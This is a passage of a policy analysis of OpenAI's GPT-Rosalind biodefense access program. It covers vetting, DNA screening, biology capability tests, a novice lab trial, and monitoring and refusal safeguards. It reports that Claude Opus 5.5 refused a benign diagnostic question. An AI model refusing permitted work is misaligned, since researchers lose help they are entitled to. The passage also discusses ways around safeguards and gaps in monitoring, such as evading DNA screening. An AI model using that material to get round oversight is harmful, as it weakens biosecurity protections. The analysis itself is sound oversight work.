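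OpenAI writes that its work "should be measured against" results such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures, but the plan contains no numerical targets or dates, so it would be hard to show later that the program had failed. Even publishing how many sponsored tools a health agency was using after a year would make the claim of public benefit easier to test.

### Vague criteria and a company that decides alone

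Critics had objected to this kind of arrangement before the Biodefense program existed. In the TIME article, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared it to letting companies decide how much toxic pollution may enter a child's drinking water. Leahy argued that under the separation of powers the decision belongs to the government, even if it may regulate badly. Representative Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, also saw a role for the federal government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the same shift in computer security, where AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools and where access to models has become a competitive advantage.

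These objections have less force against the choice of which projects to fund. Companies and foundations routinely choose whom to support, and few people think a government should approve each gift. A rejected developer can also ask to use GPT-Rosalind as a paying customer, so OpenAI can decline to sponsor a team without shutting it out of the model, though this option is of little use to a nonprofit with no money to spare.

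OpenAI decides who is safe enough to have the model, and no public body sets the standard or hears an appeal. Wrongly admitting a team could harm people who have no connection with the company and no say in its choice, while wrongly excluding one may leave a region without a defense that its neighbors have. In OpenAI's defense, no law required it to restrict GPT-Rosalind at all, and without a public process it could only release the model to everyone, keep it from everyone or choose for itself who gets it. Choosing for itself was probably the most responsible option, but it could still choose in a more open way.

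The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers sort their tools by risk and check users accordingly, and it gives guidance on how to establish that a user is legitimate. NTI wants the criteria to be "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied". OpenAI's criteria are partly transparent, because applicants can read what makes a proposal strong and which topics to cover. They are also defensible, since most biosecurity specialists would probably agree that a sponsored project should be useful, competent and secure. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI applies them consistently. "Technically credible" and "clear public benefit" can be interpreted in many ways, and only the accepted and rejected proposals would show how OpenAI interprets them.

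CEPI, one of the organizations to which OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind, intends to define "clear, objective criteria" in advance for every level of access to its own platform. Objective criteria are perhaps easier to promise for a platform still in preparation than to apply to real proposals, and some judgment will always remain. A reviewer can confirm objectively that an organization has named a safety officer, but can't measure in the same way whether a new idea for detecting outbreaks is promising.

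### What OpenAI has not published

By late November 2026, six months after the launch, OpenAI had still not made public:

- who reviews the proposals, what expertise they have, and whether anyone outside the company takes part;
- how the reviewers score or rank proposals, and how much weight they give to safety;
- how many teams have applied, how many it has accepted, and how long it takes to decide;
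- how long a sponsorship lasts, how much use of the API it covers, and whether a team can renew it;
- how it handles conflicts of interest, or whether a rejected team can appeal.

OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this private. Someone who knew which answers satisfied the reviewers could invent a laboratory to match, and applicants might pressure reviewers whose names were public. OpenAI could publish most of the list without these risks. For example, the number of applications and approvals from each region would show whether teams like the one in Ghana are ever accepted, without helping impostors.

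## The first developers and public bodies given access

OpenAI named the first participants in its 29 May 2026 announcement. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software for screening DNA orders, is the clearest example of a sponsored developer. Under a heading about government partners, OpenAI also described work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and the vaccine coalition CEPI.

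SecureDNA, a nonprofit that offers screening software to DNA makers, was probably a sponsored developer too, but the evidence is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports, citing OpenAI, that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA were both using the model for DNA screening. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness* says the same. Neither outlet says who pays for SecureDNA's use, and SecureDNA does not appear to have publicly confirmed the arrangement.

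| Organization | Track | Plan as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Sponsored developer | Assess suspicious DNA orders |
| SecureDNA | Probably sponsored developer | Screen DNA orders |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Government | Design and evaluate medical countermeasures |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Grouped with government partners | Find useful variants of enzymes |
| CEPI | Grouped with government partners | Speed up vaccine development |

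APL belongs to a private university and CEPI is an international partnership, so neither is a government agency. They presumably count as "allied partners", a phrase OpenAI does not define.

The first group probably included more developers, because OpenAI described the group's work as ranging from prevention and early detection to medical countermeasures, which is much broader than DNA screening. Buntz reported that OpenAI was also preparing to bring in federal public health agencies, but did not name any. The announcement mentions Los Alamos National Laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute and a few others, but only as organizations that had already worked with OpenAI on biosecurity. OpenAI has not added new participants to the announcement since.

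### How DNA synthesis screening works

Biologists can order a piece of DNA by sending a manufacturer its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T. The manufacturer builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories make DNA themselves on a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. Both methods are convenient for ordinary research, but someone could also try to use them to make a dangerous virus, because its genetic code can be written out in the same way.

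Screening takes place between the order and the shipment. An order shows the manufacturer both what the customer wants and who the customer is, as IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from a US think tank, points out. A typical check goes like this:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with a library of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a trained reviewer works out what the match is and whether it matters.
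3. The reviewer considers whether this customer has a legitimate use for it, and may ask for an explanation.
4. The manufacturer ships the order or refuses it, and can report a suspicious customer to the police.

*More Than Just A, T, C, and G* reports that about 80% of orders are screened. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that existing US frameworks improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private manufacturer, so someone with bad intentions could look for a careless manufacturer. This may change, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes US policy as moving from voluntary practice towards executive and legislative action, with support from both parties and the industry. Until then, better software will protect people only where manufacturers choose to use it.

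### Matching a sequence and predicting what it does

The software checks whether an order resembles any sequence in a library, but not what the sequence does. It can raise a false alarm because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. It can also miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the library. Two proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and do the same thing in the body, and AI can now help design proteins unlike any found in nature.

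Function-based screening tries to predict what the ordered DNA would do. The software works out which protein the DNA encodes and estimates whether that protein would, for example, act as a toxin, even if no listed toxin has a similar sequence. This prediction is less certain than a sequence match. Toxins are probably the easiest to start with, since a single protein can cause harm. A virus's ability to spread depends on many parts working together, so it would be much harder to judge from one part.

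*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that screening against lists is uneven across the industry and will probably fail over time to detect AI-generated agents. It proposes sorting orders into risk levels by function, which could also spare manufacturers some work on harmless orders.

Published tests of existing tools are more encouraging than this argument might suggest. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes a project that tested screening software on AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. Some tools could not detect them reliably at first. After developers improved the software, the tools caught on average 97% of the versions that computers estimated were more likely to still work. Horvitz (2026) put four improved tools through a harder test in *The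 limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two exceeded the standard in the US screening framework, and upgrades improved the others.

Matching is therefore still useful. But Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, considers it urgent to develop other approaches because AI design keeps advancing. One complementary idea is to watermark proteins as AI tools design them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that does this without degrading the protein's function. A DNA maker could then recognize AI designs, but only those from tools that add the watermark.

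### Why Fourth Eon needs a model that will discuss hazards

Fourth Eon is starting with function-based screening of DNA orders, including orders for novel designs. Gary Abel, its co-founder and chief scientist, said in OpenAI's announcement that the company was "excited to test" GPT-Rosalind in screening systems that analyze sequences and write detailed threat assessments.

A customer might order DNA for a protein that matches nothing in the library but that the software predicts will act like a toxin. It would help the reviewer deciding whether to hold the order to know how the suspected toxin harms people, whether the ordered piece contains the harmful part, and whether doctors or researchers have an ordinary use for it, as they do for botulinum toxin. A model that doesn't answer questions about how toxins work would be least useful for orders like this one, which are the most important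 to review correctly.

OpenAI's general models could fail here even if they answered most questions, because a monitor might leave the software with an unfinished assessment. A screening company also sends suspicious sequences all day, so its traffic could closely resemble that of someone trying to build a weapon, and OpenAI might cut off the company's access under the rules introduced with GPT-5.

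Even GPT-Rosalind may not answer every question a screening company has. Fourth Eon has a good reason to ask which dangerous orders its own software would miss, but that question is close to a request for help evading screening, which OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-Rosalind would answer an approved developer who asks this.

It is also unclear how much of the screening GPT-Rosalind would do. Specialized protein models can predict function, so it may be more useful for gathering the evidence and explaining it to a reviewer. This would save time, but a fluent, wrong explanation could persuade a busy reviewer to approve a dangerous order. Fourth Eon could test for this by running past orders with known answers through the system, then counting the dangerous ones it clears and the harmless ones it delays.

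### Countermeasures, enzymes and vaccines

The three organizations grouped with government partners work mainly on treating or preventing disease. Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory in California, combines AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory experiments to design and evaluate medical countermeasures. For instance, researchers might simulate how thousands of candidate antibodies attach to a virus, then make and test the most promising ones. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's Bioresilience Incubator, said it was examining how AI could help scientists interpret data, identify stronger candidates and connect the simulations with the experiments. Livermore can check the model's suggestions in its own laboratories, which fits OpenAI's preference for partners that can validate the model's output.

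APL intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for engineering proteins. It wants to speed up the search through many altered versions of an enzyme for those that work best. Enzymes speed up chemical reactions, so a good variant might serve as a drug or break down a poison. APL also plans to use the platform to characterize emerging biological threats. This is perhaps the most sensitive use in the announcement, since knowing what makes a new agent dangerous is dual-use.

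CEPI funds and coordinates vaccine development across countries. Under its 100 Days Mission, it aims to have a safe and effective vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, according to The AI Track. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months. GPT-Rosalind could plausibly save time in the early weeks, when scientists read earlier research and choose which part of a virus to target. It can't speed up volunteers' immune responses in a clinical trial, and it can do little to shorten the time it takes to build or convert a factory.

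An outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda made the need immediate in May 2026. The World Health Organization declared it a public health emergency on 17 May, twelve days before OpenAI's announcement. Buntz notes that this strain had no licensed vaccine. Existing Ebola vaccines protect against a different species of the virus.

### How government bodies get access

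OpenAI limits business verification and compliance screening to applicants outside government. Its action plan describes a separate route for government agencies, Government Trusted Access, based on how the agency will use the model. The work must be part of a bounded mission, only authorized users can take part, and experts review the scientific results. OpenAI also promises strong data protection and safeguards that match the sensitivity of the work.

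Skipping the business check makes sense for a public agency. A health ministry has no owners to look up in a company register, and an impostor would find it hard to invent one. It is more useful to ask what a large agency will do with the model, since one department may develop vaccines while another does secret defense work. Approving a particular mission lets OpenAI admit only the vaccine department. However, OpenAI has not published how it judges a mission or how it would notice that an agency had gone beyond the approved one.

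Government employees can also pose an insider risk. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Vetting the institution would not have caught this, and requiring an approved mission might not have either, because the scientist's job included working with anthrax. Requiring authorized users and expert review could help, depending on how strictly the laboratory applies these rules.

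It is less clear how OpenAI checked APL and CEPI. If OpenAI applies its rule literally, they should go through business verification as private or international organizations, but they may have skipped it if OpenAI treats them as government partners. This probably mattered little, because both are easy to identify.

### Results by December 2026

OpenAI had not published any results from Rosalind Biodefense by early December 2026, six months after the launch. In May, it had said that Fourth Eon was looking forward to testing the model, APL intended to integrate it, Livermore was examining how AI could help, and CEPI was receiving access.

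Some press coverage made the work sound further along. The Decoder wrote that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA "are using" the model for DNA screening, and Buntz wrote that CEPI was applying it to vaccine development, including against the Ebola outbreak. OpenAI said only that it was extending access to CEPI, whose mission includes work on that outbreak. This doesn't establish that anyone had used GPT-Rosalind on an Ebola vaccine.

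GPT-Rosalind has produced findings in other research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports on a project by OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research, in which scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes and measured the effects across about 7.7 million cells. Nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents processed the results in 32 minutes and proposed biological explanations, which still need laboratory tests. This suggests that the model could help a biodefense team with a very large dataset, but it does not show that a sponsored tool has detected an outbreak or stopped a dangerous order.

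The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, gave $17.2 million to SecureBio Detection, which began at MIT in 2021 as the Nucleic Acid Observatory and looks for new pathogens by metagenomic sequencing. The grant is separate from sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, so it should not count as a result of the program. SecureBio aims to use the money to cut the time its system takes from fourteen days to three, which could be more valuable to public health than free use of a model.

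The lack of results is weak evidence that the projects are failing, because six months is a short time to build and test a public-health tool, and some teams may be withholding hazardous findings.

### What the choices suggest about selection

OpenAI chose organizations that already had expertise and, in most cases, a public reputation. Buntz reported that OpenAI had previously deployed its technology at Livermore. Starting with such organizations was sensible, because a familiar partner is easier to vet and more likely to notice when the model is wrong. But it is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI chose an organization for its project, its security or an existing relationship.

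The known projects also leave gaps. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) divide pandemic defense into four layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. DNA screening delays an attacker, while vaccines and drugs combat the disease. OpenAI also invited proposals for detecting outbreaks and for helping people withstand them, for example with better masks or cleaner air, but none of the five organizations in the table joined mainly to do either. OpenAI may have sponsored such work without publicizing it much, or may have received few good proposals.

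OpenAI announced these organizations on the day it began taking applications, so they can't have entered through the public competition for sponsorship. Their selection is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats a proposal from a team it has never heard of.

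## What tests showed about misuse risk, June to October 2026

If OpenAI approves the wrong organization, the possible harm depends partly on how much GPT-Rosalind adds to what that organization could get elsewhere. The June 2026 system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 reports six tests that help estimate this added capability. OpenAI compared the model with its parent, GPT-5.5, and with GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model run with about ten times the computing budget. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did best at troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures, and GPT-5.5 Pro did best at virology.

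### Six biology tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5

| Test | The model's task | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Correct a serious error in a published procedure | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct a subtle error in an unpublished procedure | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
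| Virology troubleshooting | Choose the causes and remedies of a failed experiment | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Protein binding | Find the one protein in five that attaches to its target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DNA design | Design a better sequence than a free program does | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

For ProtocolQA, OpenAI adapted 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organization FutureHouse so that the model had to write its own answers. Each question describes a common laboratory procedure that contains a mistake, and the result it produced, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. The three models' scores were within about one question of each other.

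TroubleshootingBench is harder to pass from memory. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions per procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 by nine percentage points. Its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was about six of the 156 questions, and OpenAI gives no margin of error, so chance may explain some of that lead.

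OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, and the biorisk test covers all of them. OpenAI wrote the test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and focused on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up at the bench or from colleagues and seldom write down. SecureBio supplied the virology questions, which can have more than one correct answer. Neither set is public, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

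In the protein test, OpenAI asked models to identify which of five closely similar proteins attach to a target. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, had rated all five as likely to attach, but only one did so in the laboratory. OpenAI chose this task because it thinks a model would need expert knowledge of how a sequence determines function to be useful for offensive purposes. It set its threshold for concern at 50%. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored about 3%, even with a computer and a web browser. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, but OpenAI had not told the models that only one worked.

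The DNA test concerned transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. The model had to design DNA sequences that particular factors would attach to strongly, and OpenAI compared the results with those of Ledidi, a free design program. OpenAI would have considered the ability significant if the model won 80% of the comparisons. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won about 14%, so a user would usually do better with the free program.

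OpenAI writes that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. Its tables show that the model also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA, by about one question, and on DNA design, by about one design. These gaps are so small that the mistake hardly matters.

### Why OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in biology, as it had GPT-5.5. The High threshold concerns help for novices who want to create a known threat, and the troubleshooting and knowledge tests bear on this most directly. OpenAI doesn't state what score on any of these tests would count as High, so the rating is a judgment that readers can't check against a cutoff. The rating is consistent with GPT-5.5's, since the specialized model did about as well as that general model.

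OpenAI says less about why the model falls below Critical, the threshold for models that can help experts develop highly dangerous new threats or can complete the work without people. The best evidence is the two design tests, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored far below both levels of concern.

OpenAI justifies the 50% level for protein binding by pointing out that errors accumulate over a long project. A ten-step project succeeds about 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, but only about once in a thousand attempts if each step works half the time. A model that rarely recognizes a working protein would be little help to someone who has to pay for every experiment.

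Still, protein binding and gene control are small parts of biology. None of the six tests measured whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could run laboratory equipment and finish a project by itself, which is the other way to reach Critical. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and can't definitively predict misuse.

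### What the vetting protects

GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on four of the six tests, though by less than a point on two of them. OpenAI had expected this in virology and biothreat creation, because it had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on either. A would-be attacker would probably be most interested in these two subjects. If both models answered every question equally freely, the attacker would have little reason to prefer GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

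General models refuse some questions, however. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio sent OpenAI's July flagship a mixture of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models, with the help of automated safeguards around them, refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

Since GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses less, the vetting controls access to its less restricted answers at least as much as to any knowledge unique to it. The vetting also controls access to some additional skill, because the model's clearest lead was on unpublished procedures and subtle mistakes, which are closer to the problems of a working laboratory than published examples are.

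This limits what even perfect vetting could achieve, because someone who found a reliable way around a general model's safeguards would have most of GPT-Rosalind's knowledge without applying to OpenAI. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that getting around safeguards may not always be difficult, though an answer to a high-risk prompt isn't necessarily useful.

OpenAI published no refusal rate for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in the June card, so outsiders can see roughly how much the model knows but not how much more of that knowledge an approved user can obtain. OpenAI could let SecureBio send the same prompts to GPT-Rosalind and to a general model, then publish both refusal rates without revealing any of the answers.

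It is also unclear whether OpenAI removed the general models' refusals before the June tests. If GPT-5.5 Pro refused some questions, its scores understate its knowledge, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5's advantage in knowledge is even smaller than it appears in the table.

### GPT-Rosalind-6 and newer general models

For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept the four troubleshooting and knowledge tests but replaced the two design tests. The October addendum lists four new ones:

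- AAV capsid packaging prediction, which concerns the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy
- SHP2 protein function prediction, about a human protein involved in cell signaling
- a coronavirus-ACE2 cell-entry screen, named for the human protein that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells
- phage-plasmid co-evolution, which involves viruses that infect bacteria and small rings of DNA that bacteria carry

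The coronavirus test appears to be the most relevant to pandemic risk. All four tests seem to require predictions about biological function or evolution, so OpenAI probably learns more from them about expert-level abilities than about how much the model could help a novice. OpenAI very likely rates GPT-Rosalind-6 at least High in biology, as it did the model's predecessor.

General models have also improved at protein design since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, describes general models that design new proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests of the designs found evidence of binding across five targets. Designing a protein is a different task from choosing among five near-identical ones, so this result can't be compared with the 3% score from June. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the low June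 scores as a lasting limit.

In SecureBio's testing, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the automated biology filters switched off scored about 61% in virology, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio counted only the questions the model answered, so the score reflects the model's knowledge, not the help a member of the public would receive. The model did slightly better than its predecessor in virology and worse in molecular biology, and SecureBio saw no distinct overall leap in ability. Still, a general model now far outscores the typical expert on these questions, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI can restrict the knowledge itself through GPT-Rosalind's vetting.

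OpenAI has also begun to test general models on work that resembles research. Unlike the June card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several exploratory tests. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. In another, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. This kind of test addresses the question about independent laboratory work that the June tests left open, but a simulation leaves out the physical difficulties.

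### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model's good test scores do not show that a person using it can get an experiment to work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only.

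The researchers deliberately made the work hard. They gave participants goals but no procedures, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They also used versions of the models without safety classifiers, the automated filters that might have blocked an answer. The trial resembled the release of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in this respect.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. A larger share of people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% without it). That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

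The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these people and models.

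Active Site ran the trial, and its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why the main result is imprecise. The result counted only participants who succeeded at all three core tasks, and so few did that one or two lucky people could change the outcome. Finding no significant difference therefore does not establish that there was no effect.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and found a cause other than the one commonly given, that AI could not replace hands-on skill. They looked at how participants chose which pieces of DNA to join, a step that required no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested wrong pieces as well as the right ones. Only 29 went on to use a combination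 and a method that could have worked.

Twelve people succeeded at this task, 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could well show a larger benefit.

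### From novices to skilled users

The trial tested novices, so it is weak evidence about GPT-Rosalind, whose approved users include working scientists. A trained virologist has less to gain from basic instruction, but can also describe a problem precisely and notice bad advice early. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent expected experienced people to benefit most, but they had not measured this.

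Hong and colleagues checked whether participants with more biology experience gained more from AI, and found no sign that they did. But they could check this only for growing cells, and 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. Because the comparison was mostly among people with little experience, it can't establish much about professionals.

The trial also used older models, since it ended in August 2025, almost ten months before OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with its additional biological training. The trial can show that GPT-Rosalind is safe only if neither the newer model nor the user's training makes much difference. The improved test scores don't prove that it is dangerous, because the trial gives some reason to doubt that better answers lead to successful experiments.

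A more informative trial would give trained scientists harmless laboratory tasks and compare those using GPT-Rosalind with those using a general model under its normal safeguards. A third group could use only the internet. The difference between the two AI groups would directly measure what OpenAI's vetting protects. A large AI company could afford such a trial. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the novice trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. Time could be a greater problem, because the novice trial took a team of four more than a year, and OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind in just over six months.

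## Rules, monitoring and withdrawal of access, from June 2026

After approving an organization, OpenAI has three further ways to prevent misuse: limits on what the model will answer, monitoring, and rules the customer must follow. In its system card of 3 June 2026, OpenAI lists these and its review of applicants as the four safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

| Safeguard | What it involves | When it can prevent harm |
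|---|---|---|
| Access review | OpenAI examines the applicant's mission, intended use, governance and security | Before anyone has the model |
| Model limits | The model refuses malicious requests for help with weapons or hacking | When someone asks a question |
| Monitoring and enforcement | OpenAI looks for signs of abuse and can restrict or end access | After an answer, but possibly before the next one |
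| Contractual security duties | The customer controls which people can use the model | Throughout |

OpenAI treats the first as the primary safeguard. Its Safety Advisory Group approved the plan and found that it sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The card includes that conclusion but not the group's reasoning.

### Refusals without real-time blocking

No monitor can cut off an answer, so OpenAI depends on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 itself to refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions but refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable someone to make a biological weapon.

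A request therefore has to be malicious, and the answer has to be of real use. Someone who announces a plan to infect a city and asks how to grow the virus meets both conditions, while the earlier question about a failed virus culture could meet only the second. The model may well also refuse requests that are alarming even without a stated motive, such as one for a complete plan to produce and spread a disease agent. OpenAI does not explain in the card where it drew the line.

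OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* described a different approach in August 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to focus on whether its answer is safe, so that it can help as much as safety limits allow even when the user's intent is unclear. A general answer is usually enough for the public, but a virologist may need the detail that the model leaves out.

Outside biology, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has the same safety training as GPT-5.5. It refuses clear requests for help spreading malware, stealing passwords or copying data out of someone else's system. This is sensible, since a laboratory may need to discuss toxins but does not need to deploy malware. However, OpenAI does not say that it kept real-time blocking for these requests, so the model's training may be the only safeguard against a harmful answer.

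OpenAI does not say in the card why it left out real-time blocking. It probably did so because blocking can hinder legitimate research, which users of other companies' models have also complained about. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which two researchers asked six models to explain a method of breaking open human cells in a patient's sample and destroying the DNA inside, so that a laboratory can find the microbes more easily. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An older Claude model and all four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered, and one of the researchers, an expert in the subject, gave the best two answers 85%.

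This case shows that a safeguard can stop ordinary diagnostic work, and that a frustrated researcher can then turn to a model that someone can run with no company watching for misuse. But it was one question with one judge, on another company's model, so it can't show how often OpenAI's blocking would get in a scientist's way.

Still, OpenAI could have used the narrow blocking of weaponization answers that it had kept under the Special Access Program. On GPT-Rosalind-5.5, this would have given OpenAI a second chance to stop the worst requests. It would sometimes have interrupted customers who study toxins, but probably far less often than the full set of monitors on a flagship model. OpenAI does not explain why it dropped this blocking.

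The omission is also unusual for OpenAI. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes blocking safeguards in the company's general approach, along with model alignment, monitoring and isolated environments for testing. OpenAI described the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6 separately in October, so the June arrangement may not apply to that newer model.

### What customers must do

OpenAI holds approved customers to much the same rules as applicants. They must limit the model to authorized users with a legitimate need, apply least-privilege access and insider-risk controls, and remove users who no longer need the model. They must also give users suitable onboarding, which presumably means teaching them the rules before they start.

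A hypothetical company with thirty employees screens DNA orders for manufacturers. Five analysts assess suspicious orders and need GPT-Rosalind every day. Two engineers maintain the software that sends it questions, and could do most of their testing with harmless sequences. The sales staff have no reason to use it. Under least-privilege access, the company would give the analysts full access, the engineers a restricted account for testing, and everyone else no access.

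In workspaces where customers can define their own roles, OpenAI advises them to leave the model off for ordinary members and turn it on only for a role assigned to approved users. A change can take up to five minutes to take effect. If an analyst has two roles that allow the model and an administrator turns it off in one, the analyst keeps access through the other, so a company could easily believe that it had removed a departing employee's access when it hadn't. The company would also need to replace any API key (a secret string of characters that a program sends to identify its account) that the employee could have copied.

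OpenAI clearly prohibits customers from sharing login details or letting outsiders use the model, but it states most of the security duties as aims. For instance, it asks for "strong identity and access management" without naming a login method. The contracts may well be more exact. The card also has nothing about inspections, so OpenAI probably learns about many weaknesses only if the customer reports them or an incident exposes them.

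### What OpenAI monitors

According to the card, OpenAI designed its monitoring to find signs of biological weaponization, malicious hacking, unauthorized access, and use that differs materially from the purpose it approved. OpenAI gives no examples of these signs, so the examples below are only plausible ones.

- Automated safety classifiers are programs that sort text by risk. One might flag a question about making a toxin more stable.
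- Account and organization indicators concern behavior, such as a sudden jump in the number of questions.
- Customer information could include the original application, a reply to a query from OpenAI, or a report of a stolen laptop.
- Specialists review potentially high-risk activity, but only "where available".

OpenAI considers both how risky the activity is and what it appears to be for. A question about how a virus enters human cells would seem normal from a vaccine laboratory but strange from a company that OpenAI approved to study wheat. The main advantage of monitoring known customers is that reviewers can make this comparison, while reviewers of a public chatbot usually have only the conversation.

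The process also depends on how the customer has set up the model and what information OpenAI has. Under a setting called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep a customer's questions and answers after processing them. A drug company might want this to protect its trade secrets, but it would leave a specialist little to review. OpenAI says approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself turn this setting on, which leaves open whether some approved customers have it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its Discovery tier more strictly than its Research tier.

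Even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms, because very few approved users are likely to be planning an attack. Suppose users ask a million questions in a month, and ten come from someone trying to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A specialist reviewing fifty alerts a day would need about 200 working days to get through them.

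These figures are invented, and OpenAI gives no real ones. The June card does not report error rates for the monitoring or the number of alerts or revocations. OpenAI published the card when it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so it could hardly have counted alerts for that model, but it could have tested the classifiers beforehand. It had tested ChatGPT agent's monitor and published the share of dangerous content that the monitor caught.

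### An alert at a screening company

Suppose the screening company receives an order for a protein that looks like a heavily altered plant toxin. An analyst asks GPT-Rosalind-5.5 whether the altered version would probably still be poisonous. The model answers, and the analyst holds the order. To test whether the company's software would catch other altered versions, the analyst then asks which changes would keep the protein poisonous but make it harder to recognize, which an attacker would also want to know.

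The model might refuse the second question. If it answers, the process could continue like this:

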